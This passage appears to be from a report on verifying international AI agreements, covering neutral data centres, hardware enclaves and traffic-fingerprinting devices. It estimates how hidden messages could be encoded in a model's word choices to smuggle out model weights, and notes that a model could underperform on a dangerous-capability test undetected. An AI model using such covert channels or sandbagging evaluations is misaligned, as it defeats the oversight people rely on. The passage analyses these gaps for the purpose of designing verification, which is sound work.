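Each of the six layers, if fully built, should detect violations on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, judge that the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that cheats could get around the other three (chip features, taps and sensors) until research makes substantial progress.

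In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a neutral data centre that both sides guard. A state would run its AI work on its own chips, which would commit to fingerprints of the data. It would later bring selected data to the neutral centre. Software that both sides had inspected would check the fingerprints and apply the agreed tests, and only the verdict would leave the centre. They estimate that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

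The same report rates agreements to pool AI resources, which would include an international project, as already verifiable, on the grounds that shared institutions tend to give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the resources. Europol's history makes this look optimistic, since its member states also pool information and its own regulator did not know where most of it was.

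In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks current enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models. He warns that it might be "foolhardy" to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break one, and expects a more robust system to take a few years. An international project would probably need the more robust system.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed one part of such a system, a device that fingerprints all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The overseer receives only the fingerprints and can later demand the data behind any of them. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, gives the project a copy of everything the overseer receives, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. The device would also standardise the traffic's timing and labels, which someone could otherwise use to send hidden messages.

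Hidden messages could still leave in the model's answers. Because re-runs tolerate tiny differences, a cheat could choose between nearly equal words to carry about 0.1 bits of information per token. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate someone could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, with every chip busy and the cheat controlling all the answers. Making re-runs exactly repeatable would largely prevent such leaks, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for this. But nobody has built and tested the device, and the design assumes that guards prevent any other connection to the outside.

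### What a valid proof leaves open

These tools can show that a record is unchanged or that a calculation was correct, but none of them shows that the records are complete. Taps and sensors could reveal undeclared work in a known data centre, but finding an unknown one would still take chip tracking, intelligence or an insider.

Enclaves also depend on the hardware maker. Users can inspect most of the software, but the maker keeps the lowest layers secret, and anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could forge an attestation. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the chips in these trials, are all American companies. In a project where the United States held most of the votes, other members would have to believe that the US government had not pressed a company for help. They could repeat each test on enclaves from several makers and choose which result to believe, but Schnabl and colleagues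 point out that this makes secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one maker's enclave could expose them.

People still have to agree on what to run. *Double Blind Evals*, citing the 2024 trial, says that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the computing does. An international project would multiply that work if every member had to approve each test, and a member could stall a test by repeatedly questioning the code.

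A correctly run test may also measure the wrong thing. An enclave can prove that a model scored badly on a test about biological weapons, but not that the model performed as well as it could. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate problem, since proving that a developer kept to a computing limit does not show that the limit prevents harm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses computing limits as a substitute because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. A project could therefore prove that it had obeyed a limit even after better training methods had made that limit useless.
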